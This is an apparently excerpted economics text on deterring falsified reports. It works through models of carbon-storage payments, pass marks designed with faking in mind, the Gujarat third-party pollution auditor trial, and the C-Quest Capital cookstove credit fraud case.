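With these costs, the first faked kilogram costs almost nothing, so any positive payment rate leads to some faking. The agency could prevent faking only by paying nothing, and then nobody would store carbon. It does better to accept 20 faked tonnes and gain 4,000.

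If every faked tonne instead cost the same amount, say 60, the landowner would fake nothing at any rate up to 60 and as much as she could at any higher rate. At a rate of 60, the agency would get 60 honest tonnes and a net gain of 4,200. Zumer and colleagues prove a similar condition for dividing a fund among claimants. Each false unit must cost at least as much as an extra claimed unit can ever bring in.

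The agency can also try to make faking harder, for example by sealing soil samples in the field. Raising k from 1 to 4 would be worth 1,500 per landowner, minus any amount the stricter rules add to the cost of proving true claims.

The revelation principle assumes that lying costs nothing, so it doesn't guarantee that the agency could do just as well with honest reports when faking is costly. Suppose the agency knows that a report of 100 tonnes means 80 true ones. It asks the landowner to report 80 and promises to add the other 20 itself. Reporting honestly would save her the 800 she used to spend on faking, but each extra tonne she reports still earns her 80, and the first few cost little to fake. She therefore fakes 20 tonnes as before, reports 100 and is paid for 120.

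*Score-based mechanisms* recovers a version of the revelation principle by separating what people say, which they can falsify for free, from the evidence they submit. If submitting evidence counts as an action, like effort, the principal can limit itself to schemes in which people tell the truth and follow instructions about what to submit. The principal may instruct some of them to submit falsified evidence.

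A simpler scheme that uses only the evidence often does just as well. For a yes-or-no decision, the scheme can ignore what people say without doing worse, provided it does not choose at random what evidence to request. *Score-based mechanisms* gives an example in which random requests help. A college wants every applicant with a high score, and also those with low scores who like football. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant, and faking a high score costs 1. If the college admits only applicants with high scores, the football fans with low scores fake high ones and get no net benefit.

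A college that dislikes this waste can admit everyone who claims to like football but demand a high score from them only three times in four. It gives other low scorers a one-in-four chance of admission without faking. A low scorer who falsely claims to like football has the same chance of getting in without faking. Otherwise they have to fake the score, which leaves them no better off than if they were rejected, so they gain nothing by pretending.

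### Thresholds and smooth payments

Many programmes pay a lump sum to everyone who passes a threshold. Suppose landowners' true outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 tonnes, and k is 4, so that faking x tonnes costs 2x². The agency can pay 1,000 to everyone who reports at least 50 tonnes, or 10 for each tonne reported. If everyone reported honestly, either rule would cost the agency an average of 500 per landowner.

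Under the threshold rule, a landowner with 45 tonnes can spend 50 on faking and gain 1,000. Anyone less than about 22 tonnes short of the threshold gains by faking the difference, so about 22 landowners in every hundred receive 1,000 they are not due. Reports cluster just above the threshold, as pollution readings may cluster just below a legal limit. Under the smooth rule, every landowner fakes 2.5 tonnes and receives an extra 25.

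| | 1,000 at 50 tonnes | 10 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Faked tonnes per landowner | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Overpayment per landowner | 224 | 25 |
| Spent on faking per landowner | 75 | 12.50 |

The average amount of faking is the same under both rules, but the agency overpays nine times as much under the threshold rule, because the last tonne needed to reach the threshold earns the whole 1,000, while a faked tonne under the smooth rule earns only 10.

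### Setting the pass mark too high on purpose

Some decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to grant a label or permit. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) looks for the best test in such cases. One of its examples is vehicle emissions testing, which manufacturers have cheated with software that makes a car run cleaner during the test. In the model, the participant always wants approval and can secretly fake the result. The designer knows what faking costs and commits to a test. The model also assumes that one large fake costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it.

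Suppose a label is worth 1,000 to any landowner, and the agency wants to give it only to woodlands that store at least 60 tonnes. Woodlands are spread evenly between 0 and 100 tonnes, landowners can only overstate, and each faked tonne costs 50, so a landowner will fake up to 20 tonnes to get the label. If the pass mark is 60, everyone with more than 40 tonnes passes. If it is 80, landowners with 60 to 80 tonnes fake the difference, those with less don't find it worthwhile, and the label goes to exactly the woodlands that store at least 60 tonnes. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best test must involve it.

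When faking is cheaper, the agency has to accept some mistakes. The table assumes that the harm from wrongly labelling a woodland is proportional to how far it falls short of 60 tonnes.

| Cost of faking a tonne | Pass mark | Chance of a label at 60 tonnes or more | Chance at 55 tonnes | Chance at 40 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 80% | 35% | 20% |

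If faking costs 20 per tonne, the pass mark would have to be 110 to keep out every unsuitable woodland, but the scale ends at 100. A landowner with 55 tonnes could fake a result of 100 for 900 and make a profit of 100. The agency therefore gives her a 10 per cent chance of the label if she reports her true result. That chance is also worth 100, so she has no reason to fake. If faking costs 10 per tonne, guaranteeing the label at 100 would tempt even landowners with almost no carbon. The agency therefore cuts the highest chance of getting the label to 80 per cent, which discourages everyone below 20 tonnes from faking but also denies the label to a fifth of the suitable woodlands.

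*Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) also finds a use for lotteries in public programmes with scarce resources and many applicants, where the best rule allocates at random among people in the middle of the range.

The raised pass mark is hard on landowners who only just qualify. When faking costs 50 per tonne, a landowner with 60 tonnes has to spend as much on faking as the label is worth. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, faking uses up more than half of what participants would have gained if the principal could see the truth.

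The agency can do better if it can detect how much a firm fakes, even if it cannot commit to rejecting every firm that does. The test then needs a middle grade, which good and bad sites earn in proportions that make approval only just worthwhile. If a firm fakes results for its bad sites, more of them earn the middle grade and the agency stops approving any site with that grade, so the firm risks losing approvals it would have received honestly. When sites are either good or bad, the best test of this kind gives the agency at least half the benefit of knowing the truth, even when faking is free and any test would be worthless without detection.

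Repeated tests do not remove the problem of manipulation. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a principal who keeps someone on probation and cannot commit to future tests. To deter manipulation, the principal must limit how intensively it tests at any moment, so it must either wait longer for a correct decision or decide at once and risk a mistake.

### When an honest rule is better

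The raised pass mark is best for an agency that cares only about which woodlands get the label. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, also count what participants spend on faking and the harm faking does to others. They look for the best rule that gives nobody a reason to fake. Under such a rule, the chance of an award can rise between two results by no more than the cost of faking the difference, divided by the award's value.

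With a label worth 1,000 and faking at 50 per tonne, the chance of getting the label can rise by at most 5 percentage points per tonne. The best honest rule therefore raises this chance from zero at 50 tonnes to 100 per cent at 70. A landowner with 65 tonnes has a 75 per cent chance, worth 750. Under the pass mark of 80, she would spend 750 on faking to get the label, leaving her with 250. No landowner is worse off under the honest rule, and they gain 100 on average.

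The drawback of the honest rule is that it misjudges some woodlands close to the line. Out of every hundred, it wrongly gives the label to 2.5 on average and wrongly refuses it to another 2.5, all within 10 tonnes of the line. Weighted by their distance from the line, these mistakes amount to a sixth of a tonne per landowner. An agency that counts landowners' spending as equal to its own should prefer the honest rule to the raised pass mark unless it values a tonne at more than 600.

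Perez-Richet and Skreta identify four things that favour an honest rule: concern for participants' welfare, concern about the wider harm from faking, high faking costs, and a weak link between the score and what the principal values. Either of the first two can be enough by itself. As an example of wider harm, they cite a German scandal over manipulated liver waiting lists, after which organ donations fell by 20 to 40 per cent.

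The best honest rule also depends on how the cost of faking grows. If large fakes cost relatively little more than small ones, as when a manufacturer has already written the cheating software, the chance of an award can rise steeply near the line and gradually elsewhere. This rule is close to a threshold, so the principal may lose little by requiring honesty. If each extra faked unit costs more than the last, the cost of the first unit limits how fast the chance of an award can rise. With the quadratic costs used above, that limit is zero, so the only honest rule gives everyone the same chance of an award.

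Fines are part of the cost of faking, so their design affects how steeply a payment can rise while keeping reports honest. Suppose the chance of detection rises by one percentage point for each faked tonne. With a flat fine of 2,000, each faked tonne adds 20 to the expected fine, so the payment can rise by up to 20 per tonne without making faking profitable. If the fine is instead proportional to the size of the lie, the expected fine per faked tonne is close to zero for the smallest lies, and any rising payment makes some faking profitable.

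### What the agency has to know

The audit rates in the previous section depended on payments and penalties, which an agency sets or can look up. The rules in this section also depend on k, which an agency rarely knows. Suppose the agency believes k is 4 and offers 80 per tonne with a joining fee of 4,000. If k is really 1, the landowner stores 80 tonnes and fakes another 80. After the fee, the agency pays 8,800 for carbon worth 8,000.

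Caution can also backfire by driving out landowners who find faking hard while keeping those who find it easy. If the agency believes that k is 1, it offers 50 per tonne with a fee of 2,500. A landowner whose k is really 4 would earn only about 1,560 before the fee, so she stays out.

A pass mark can also be too low or too high. The mark of 80 was right for a faking cost of 50 per tonne. If the true cost is 40, landowners with 55 tonnes can reach the mark by faking. If it is 60, landowners with 62 tonnes find reaching the mark too expensive and go without a label they deserve.

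The cost of faking also varies among participants. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes work by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball on scores that reflect both a person's true quality and their skill at gaming the score. A high score may then reflect gaming skill more than quality. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* leaves open whether its lottery is still best when people differ in their means of misreporting and nobody can verify their reports.

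An agency can estimate k by taking its own measurements at a sample of sites. If it pays 80 per tonne and finds that a landowner who reported 100 tonnes has only 80, then k is the payment rate divided by the overstatement, 80 ÷ 20, or 4. This requires no penalties and far fewer audits than a scheme that relies on audits for deterrence. But if landowners know that the sample will set next year's rate, they have a reason to fake less while the agency is measuring, which would make faking look harder than it is.

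## Environmental auditors in Gujarat: a field experiment

The audit rates in the earlier sections assume that auditors report what they find. In practice, the principal often relies on a third-party auditor, an outside firm that the participant often chooses and pays. Such a firm risks losing clients when it reports bad news, so the principal has to keep the auditor honest as well as the participant. A trial in Gujarat, India, tested a way to do this at industrial plants. These plants received no payments for results, but they faced penalties for exceeding pollution limits, so a plant gained from a false reading by avoiding a penalty.

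### Auditors hired by the plants they check

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial effluent and sewage into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring polluting plants to have outside audits in addition to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board's inspections, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial.

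*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how these audits worked. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and sent its report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and each of its teams to 15 plants a year, and they allowed the board to decertify an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate.

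Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants outside the reform paid 24,000 rupees on average. A full audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. A reputation for leniency attracted clients, and auditors who skipped measurements could charge less than those who took them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but not enough to keep auditors honest across the market. In every audit market they know of, the audited firm hires the auditor. Carbon projects also hire their own verifiers.

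The board did little with reports it did not trust. Manufacturers cited this inaction when they asked the High Court to abolish the audits. In 2010 the court ruled against them and ordered the board to act on the audit findings, as Pande (2016) recounts in a teaching case.

### The design of the trial

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers selected about half of them at random for treatment, which changed the auditors' position in four ways:

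- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, independent repeat measurements that test an auditor's own report. They repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which plants the colleges would visit.
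- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these control plants, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the board. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

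### Readings just below the limit

In the control group, the colleges found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors reported about 85 per cent, so 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. In the treatment group, this share was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80 per cent.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives the share of readings for particulates (the dust and soot in chimney gases) that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

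| | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Honest readings could also bunch this way if plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. But the back-checks would then have bunched below the limit too, and they did not. At control plants, 59 per cent of the back-checks for particulates were above the limit, compared with 7 per cent of the auditors' readings.

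The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors reported. An auditor had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just below the limit took less work than taking a sample and documenting a very low reading. If so, some of the false readings saved the auditors work without helping the plant.

The treatment reduced false reporting but did not end it. Across all pollutants, it removed about 70 per cent of the average understatement. For particulates, treated auditors still reported 39 per cent of readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the colleges. *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, one of the trial's funders, describes the treated auditors' reports as statistically equal to the truth, which is too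 generous for particulates.

### The same auditor in both groups

The audit firms that volunteered for the new system might already have been more honest, in which case the treatment would have selected good auditors without changing anyone's behaviour. The researchers could test this because some firms audited treatment and control plants at the same time. Nine of the 42 audit firms did so in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second.

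Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings at treated plants with its readings at control plants. The readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants. The gap across all firms was 15 points, so selection does not explain the result. The extra income does not explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients.

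The comparison is less precise when it also allows for differences in the plants' true pollution, because it then uses only the smaller number of readings that have a matching back-check. The estimated effect within each firm is about three quarters of the effect across all firms, and a difference of that size could arise by chance about one time in eight.

### What an auditor has to lose

The condition that keeps a participant honest also applies to the auditor. Suppose that shading a report, or making it more favourable than the readings justify, is worth s to the auditor in future business. A back-check occurs with probability q and always exposes the lie, and the auditor then loses L. Honesty is at least as good when

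q × L ≥ s, or L ≥ s ÷ q.

At the trial's rate of 20 per cent, the loss must be at least five times s.

The treatment changed all three quantities. Random assignment and central payment reduced s, because the plant could no longer rehire a lenient auditor or withhold the fee from a strict one. Back-checks raised q above zero. The higher fee raised L, because an auditor removed from the scheme would lose better-paid work.

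Even an auditor who expects no future business can gain by inventing readings, because measuring costs money. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of travel, sampling and analysis at about 26,000 rupees per plant. At a back-check rate of 20 per cent, an auditor would have to lose 130,000 rupees if caught to make this unprofitable. That is almost three times the fee, so confiscating the fee for the false audit would not be enough. If the plant also offers a bribe, the loss must increase by five times the bribe.

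Decertification could cost an auditor that much, but it can happen only once. A team that shades all 15 of its reports gains 15s. If each report faces a separate 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is 96.5 per cent. Certification must therefore be worth about 15.5s to deter the team, although 5s would deter it from shading a single report. A penalty of 5s for each exposed lie would deter any number of lies.

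Accuracy pay in the second year also depended on how far an auditor's readings were, on average, from the back-checks. Using an average protects honest auditors, because the typical back-check took place ten days after the audit and a plant's pollution can change in that time, which makes a single discrepancy weak evidence of lying. But the difference between the highest and lowest rates was only 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the 26,000 an auditor could save by not measuring. On these average figures, accuracy pay could not have kept auditors honest unless they also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certification.

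### Which part of the treatment worked

The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately and every treated plant received all of them. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, or pass part of the fee back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. With random assignment but the old fees, auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements.

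Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at treated plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when accuracy pay began. Reported pollution at control plants did not jump. This suggests the pay improved accuracy, provided nothing else changed for treated plants at the same time.

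Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own, though the evidence is tentative. Once the colleges began unannounced visits to control plants, auditors who had recently seen one of their control plants checked reported more accurately at the others. The board had not promised back-checks there, so the auditors seem to have revised their view of the risk after seeing one.

The two-year trial may have been too short to reveal some weaknesses. The colleges were separately certified to audit a more polluting class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors for the plants in the trial. Over a longer period, though, auditors could learn who checks them and begin to collude with them. Auditors in both groups also arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants time to switch on their pollution controls or run their boilers more gently for the day. An unannounced back-check would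 then find higher pollution, and the auditor could lose pay for a reading that was correct when taken.

### Effects on pollution and cost

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at control plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

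The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even when auditors reported honestly.

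The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks the estimated fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against a cap because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high.

The researchers estimate that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They call these figures tentative. The estimate of harm from pollution may not apply to Gujarat, and the costs include the equipment that plants installed but not the cost of running it.

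### Inspectors' discretion and a market for particulates

At the same time, the four economists ran a second experiment, on the board's own inspections, and reported the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants, allocating the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves. In the economists' model, inspections the board targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

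Random selection therefore helps when it stops a plant from choosing its auditor, but inspecting plants purely at random makes no use of what the board already knows about which ones are dirty. The theory of random audits also supports targeting, since setting the audit rate according to the claim costs less than auditing everyone at the same rate.

The audit trial also led to work on emissions trading. According to 3ie, the researchers presented early findings at a national workshop in 2010, where the environment minister asked them for a paper on the subject. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan, 2025) reports a trial of the resulting market in Surat, where plants needed tradable permits to emit particulates. Plants in the market cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent relative to control plants, and trading lowered the cost of a given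 reduction by 11 to 14 per cent.

Under a fixed limit, a plant gains by understating its pollution only if it is over the limit, but in a market even a clean plant can gain, because every unreported kilogram saves the price of a permit. The Surat market used continuous monitors instead of occasional visits from auditors.

### Adoption without back-checks

The board's leadership approved the audit reform in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the new rules took effect only in January 2015. They require, among other things, random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

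The board changed its compliance software to adopt random assignment and fixed fees, but it did not introduce the back-checks. 3ie found that, as of 2019, the board's officials still reviewed the reports themselves and nobody repeated the measurements on site. A former official said that the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain why the back-checks were left out.

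Without back-checks, q is close to zero and no realistic loss is large enough to satisfy the auditor's condition. Reviewing a report in an office can expose a missing page or an impossible number, but not an invented reading just below the limit. Random assignment and fixed fees still reduce the auditor's gain from pleasing a client, but the auditor can still save money by skipping the measurements.

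Random assignment has continued. An order from the board in April 2020, summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), provided for it again in the following year. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, reports problems with audits of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Only six of the audit reports included a calculation of the total pollution emitted, and five of those calculations were wrong. The auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors, and the board had not asked the auditors about the missing totals.

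Pollution varies from day to day, so these mismatches do not prove that auditors lied. The sample also included refineries and power stations, which differ from the smaller plants in the trial. Back-checks soon after each audit would have helped to separate false readings from ordinary variation, but the board had few people to spare for them. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of industries it oversaw more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter.

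Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms, but neither state had a system of outside auditors, and neither had changed its rules as of 2019. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since extended random assignment to the whole country through its Environment Audit Rules. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the new audits as a way to enforce environmental standards (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026).

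The national rules leave the audit fee and the method of payment to later guidelines, so the rules alone do not guarantee that auditors will be financially independent of the plants. They also include audits commissioned by the plant among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The government can permanently bar a dishonest auditor, and the agency that registers auditors must monitor their performance, but the list of the agency's duties sets no rate for back-checks.

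If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. An official's visit could therefore serve as a back-check, but how well it deterred misreporting would depend on how often officials measured the same things soon after an audit. If they did so at 5 per cent of audited sites, auditors would gain from misreporting unless those caught lost at least 20 times what it was worth to them.

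## Cookstove carbon credits: the C-Quest Capital case

Verifiers in the carbon market often check figures that the participant has collected, whereas auditors in Gujarat at least had to take their own readings. Credits for efficient cookstoves depend heavily on such figures, because nobody can watch what thousands of rural households cook on. In 2024 C-Quest Capital, a Washington company that was among the world's largest cookstove developers, admitted that it had falsified data of this kind.

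### How a stove becomes a credit

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A cookstove developer installs efficient stoves in homes that cook over open fires or on crude stoves, and claims credits for the wood those homes no longer burn. In outline:

credits = stoves distributed × share in use × wood saved per stove × emissions factor.

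C-Quest's formula based the wood savings on the amount of wood burned in the new stove. If the new stove turns 25 per cent of the wood's energy into useful heat and the old one 10 per cent, the old stove would have needed two and a half times as much wood for the same meals. Each kilogram burned in the new stove therefore counts as 1.5 kilograms saved. As a result, a household that reports burning more wood in its new stove earns the developer more credits.

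The emissions factor converts the saved wood into carbon dioxide. It includes only the share of wood that people harvest faster than it regrows, because regrowing trees reabsorb the carbon from the rest. Experts model this share because nobody can measure it directly, according to *Discredited again*, a 2024 investigation by the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

The table shows a hypothetical project. Only the daily wood figure comes from a real survey, which C-Quest carried out in Malawi.

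| Input | Example | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves distributed | 200,000 | Developer's records |
| Share in use | 100% | Developer's household survey |
| Wood burned in the new stove | 2.35 kg a day | Developer's household survey |
| Wood saved per kg burned | 1.5 kg | Developer's stove tests |
| CO₂ per tonne of wood saved | 1.57 tonnes | Models or default values |

With these values, each stove in use earns about 2 credits a year and the project about 400,000. The last row assumes that 90 per cent of the wood does not regrow. If the true share were 30 per cent, each stove would earn about 0.7 credits a year.

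### What C-Quest changed

C-Quest settled with two US regulators in the autumn of 2024 and admitted the facts in both orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares, described three kinds of manipulation in the SEC's *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024):

- The company altered survey data on fuel use, which raised the apparent saving per stove.
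- In one project, its own data showed that the stoves fell short of the 25 per cent efficiency they needed to qualify. The results it submitted were slightly above 25 per cent. Those stoves should have earned nothing.
- It reported that every stove was in use, although the true share was typically lower.

The third kind often required no false answers. C-Quest's training materials told surveyors to visit extra households to make up for those where the stove was missing or broken. Staff also screened households in advance to check that they were using the stove.

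The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which treats carbon credits as commodities, found in its order *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024) that the company had also overstated results from projects that replaced old light bulbs with LEDs. Company staff called the falsification "managing" the data.

### How the figures passed

C-Quest's field staff sent their data to a central accounting team, which packaged it for outside verifiers to check and then for Verra, the non-profit registry that issued the credits. A verifier who compared a claim with the survey forms would have found that they agreed. The regulators treated the verifiers as recipients of the false data and accused none of them.

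The parties also had reasons not to check too closely. Developers pay their own verifiers, and Verra earned $0.20 for each credit it certified (reddmonitor, 2024, *Conflicts of interest and Verra's cancellation*). C-Quest had helped write the formula, and its founder and chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, sat on Verra's board until the end of 2023. Verra's chief executive, Mandy Rambharos, called this "not inappropriate", since board members must disclose conflicts and still follow the rules.

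The fraud came to light after several employees raised concerns in mid-2023. The board heard of them that December, and the company began an investigation. It then reported the results to the US authorities and Verra.

### What C-Quest cancelled and paid

The company concluded that about six million credits from 27 cookstove projects, some 30 per cent of all the credits it had received, should not have been issued. Verra found that only 26 of the projects were on its registry. By October 2024 it had reviewed 22 of them and cancelled 5,004,915 credits, 32 per cent of the credits those 22 projects had received. The other four reviews were not yet finished. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two thirds of the excess. In one project in Mozambique, the excess was about 1 per cent.

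The CFTC fined C-Quest $1 million, a sum it had reduced because the company cooperated. The SEC imposed no fine, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. An investor that had invested $170 million of a promised $250 million wrote down its stake by about $100 million.

The fine comes to 20 cents for each credit cancelled in that first round. At an illustrative price of $5 a credit, a company that gave up the false credits and paid 20 cents on each would lose $5.20 for every $5 it had gained. Under the honesty condition, those terms would deter fraud only if the chance of detection were at least 96 per cent.

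However, these terms are for a company that confessed, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports fining such a company less. A company that hid its fraud could expect harsher terms, and individual executives face prison. But a smaller fine also reduces the reward for exposing a fraud, because whistleblowers may receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the CFTC collects (CFTC, 2024).

### The charges against the executives

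Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy and is cooperating with prosecutors. He also admitted the facts in the CFTC's *In the Matter of Jason Steele* (2024), a settlement that imposed no financial penalty on him, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, who ran the accounting team, deny wrongdoing, and the prosecutors' account is an allegation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed about half the expected reductions. Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", and Goswami wrote that the only option left was to "revise" the results. The three men then allegedly had an outsider fill in false survey forms. Down To Earth reports that the wood figure for a Malawi project rose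 from 2.35 to 3.66 kilograms a day, which alone would have increased the project's credits by 56 per cent.

Prosecutors also allege that staff repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey sample, then reported them as working. In a civil case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kenneth Newcombe* (2024), the CFTC alleges that in 2022 Newcombe gave an employee a target number of credits per household, and that staff altered the data until the formula produced it. The CFTC wants Newcombe to repay his gains, compensate those who lost money and be permanently banned from trading.

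Newcombe has called the accusations an investor's plot to seize the company, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024). In December 2024 the judge postponed the trial while Newcombe was treated for cancer, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* lists no trial or verdict, and its last entry is the October 2024 indictment.

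### What one survey answer is worth

Developers usually survey a small sample of households and apply the result to the whole project. If they survey 200 households for the 200,000 stoves in the example, each household represents 1,000 stoves. If a stove in use earns 2 credits a year at $5 each, changing one answer from "broken" to "working" is worth $10,000 a year.

A second visit costs far less. Assume that it costs $50, including travel, and always exposes a false answer. If the registry revisits a share r of the households, and the developer loses L for each false answer exposed, honesty is at least as good when

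r ≥ $10,000 ÷ L.

| Loss per false answer exposed | Households to revisit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (the false credits only) | 200 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 (the credits and an equal fine) | 100 | $5,000 |
| $50,000 (the credits and a fine four times as large) | 40 | $2,000 |

Revisiting all 200 households would cost $10,000, which equals the gain from a single false answer and is only 0.5 per cent of the $2 million that the year's credits are worth. Even at $500 a visit, revisiting them all would cost only 5 per cent of the credits' value.

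However, these rates would not have caught C-Quest's surveyors. Suppose only 70 per cent of the stoves are in use, and surveyors keep visiting homes until they have found 200 working stoves. They need about 286 visits. The 86 extra visits cost $4,300 and bring in $600,000 of false credits. All 200 answers in the file are true, so an inspector who revisits those households will find 200 working stoves. Repairing the stoves in the sample, another form of tampering, has the same effect.

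The inspector therefore has to draw a new sample from the full list of installed stoves and arrive without warning. Twenty visits are enough to test a claim that every stove works. If only 70 per cent work, about six of the 20 will be missing or broken, and the chance of finding all 20 working is less than one in a thousand. The new sample costs $1,000. If a caught developer loses the $600,000 of false credits and pays an equal fine, the registry needs to test only about half of all such claims to deter false ones.

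Smaller exaggerations are harder to prove. Two honest surveys of 200 households in this project would typically differ by four or five percentage points by chance, and each point is worth $20,000. Fining every discrepancy would therefore punish honest developers. The registry could instead base the payment on its own survey, so that a developer would gain nothing by distorting theirs. Chance would still raise or lower the payment, but nobody could profit from that on average.

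### Who should pay the verifier

A new sample helps only if the person who draws it has no reason to please the developer. A carbon registry could copy the audit reforms tested in Gujarat without raising its fees much. At $0.20 a credit, the example project would pay the registry $80,000 a year in fees. An independent survey of all 200 households would cost $10,000, or 2.5 cents a credit.

A registry whose income rises with every credit it issues still has little incentive to commission strict surveys. A flat fee per project, paid whatever the result, would remove this conflict. It would cost small projects more per stove, because surveying 200 households costs about the same whether they represent 2,000 stoves or 200,000.

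### Cancelling credits and holding them back

Verra makes the developer replace credits issued in error. C-Quest could do so because it still held a large stock of unsold credits, and it said it would cancel only credits from this stock so that its customers were not affected. The buyers therefore kept credits that came partly from false data, while the company cancelled an equal number of others.

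Other developers have had fewer credits left to cancel. Verra sought replacements for 4.42 million credits issued to four Chinese projects after verifiers could not confirm that the paperwork was genuine. When Verra rejected the projects, it reported that buyers had already used 3.1 million of the credits to offset emissions. In a separate case, S&P Global reported that 4.08 million credits from Chinese rice projects had still not been replaced. Verra had suspended one developer's account and threatened to close it, but closure is a weak threat to a company that has sold its credits and does not plan to use the registry again.

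Replacing false credits can also cost a developer less than it earned by selling them. OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives* describes cookstove credits trading at a discount because buyers suspected over-issuance. If a developer sells false credits at $5 and later replaces them at $2, it keeps $3 on each. A scandal makes this more likely by lowering the price of credits. The registry could avoid the problem by demanding the original sale price instead of a replacement credit.

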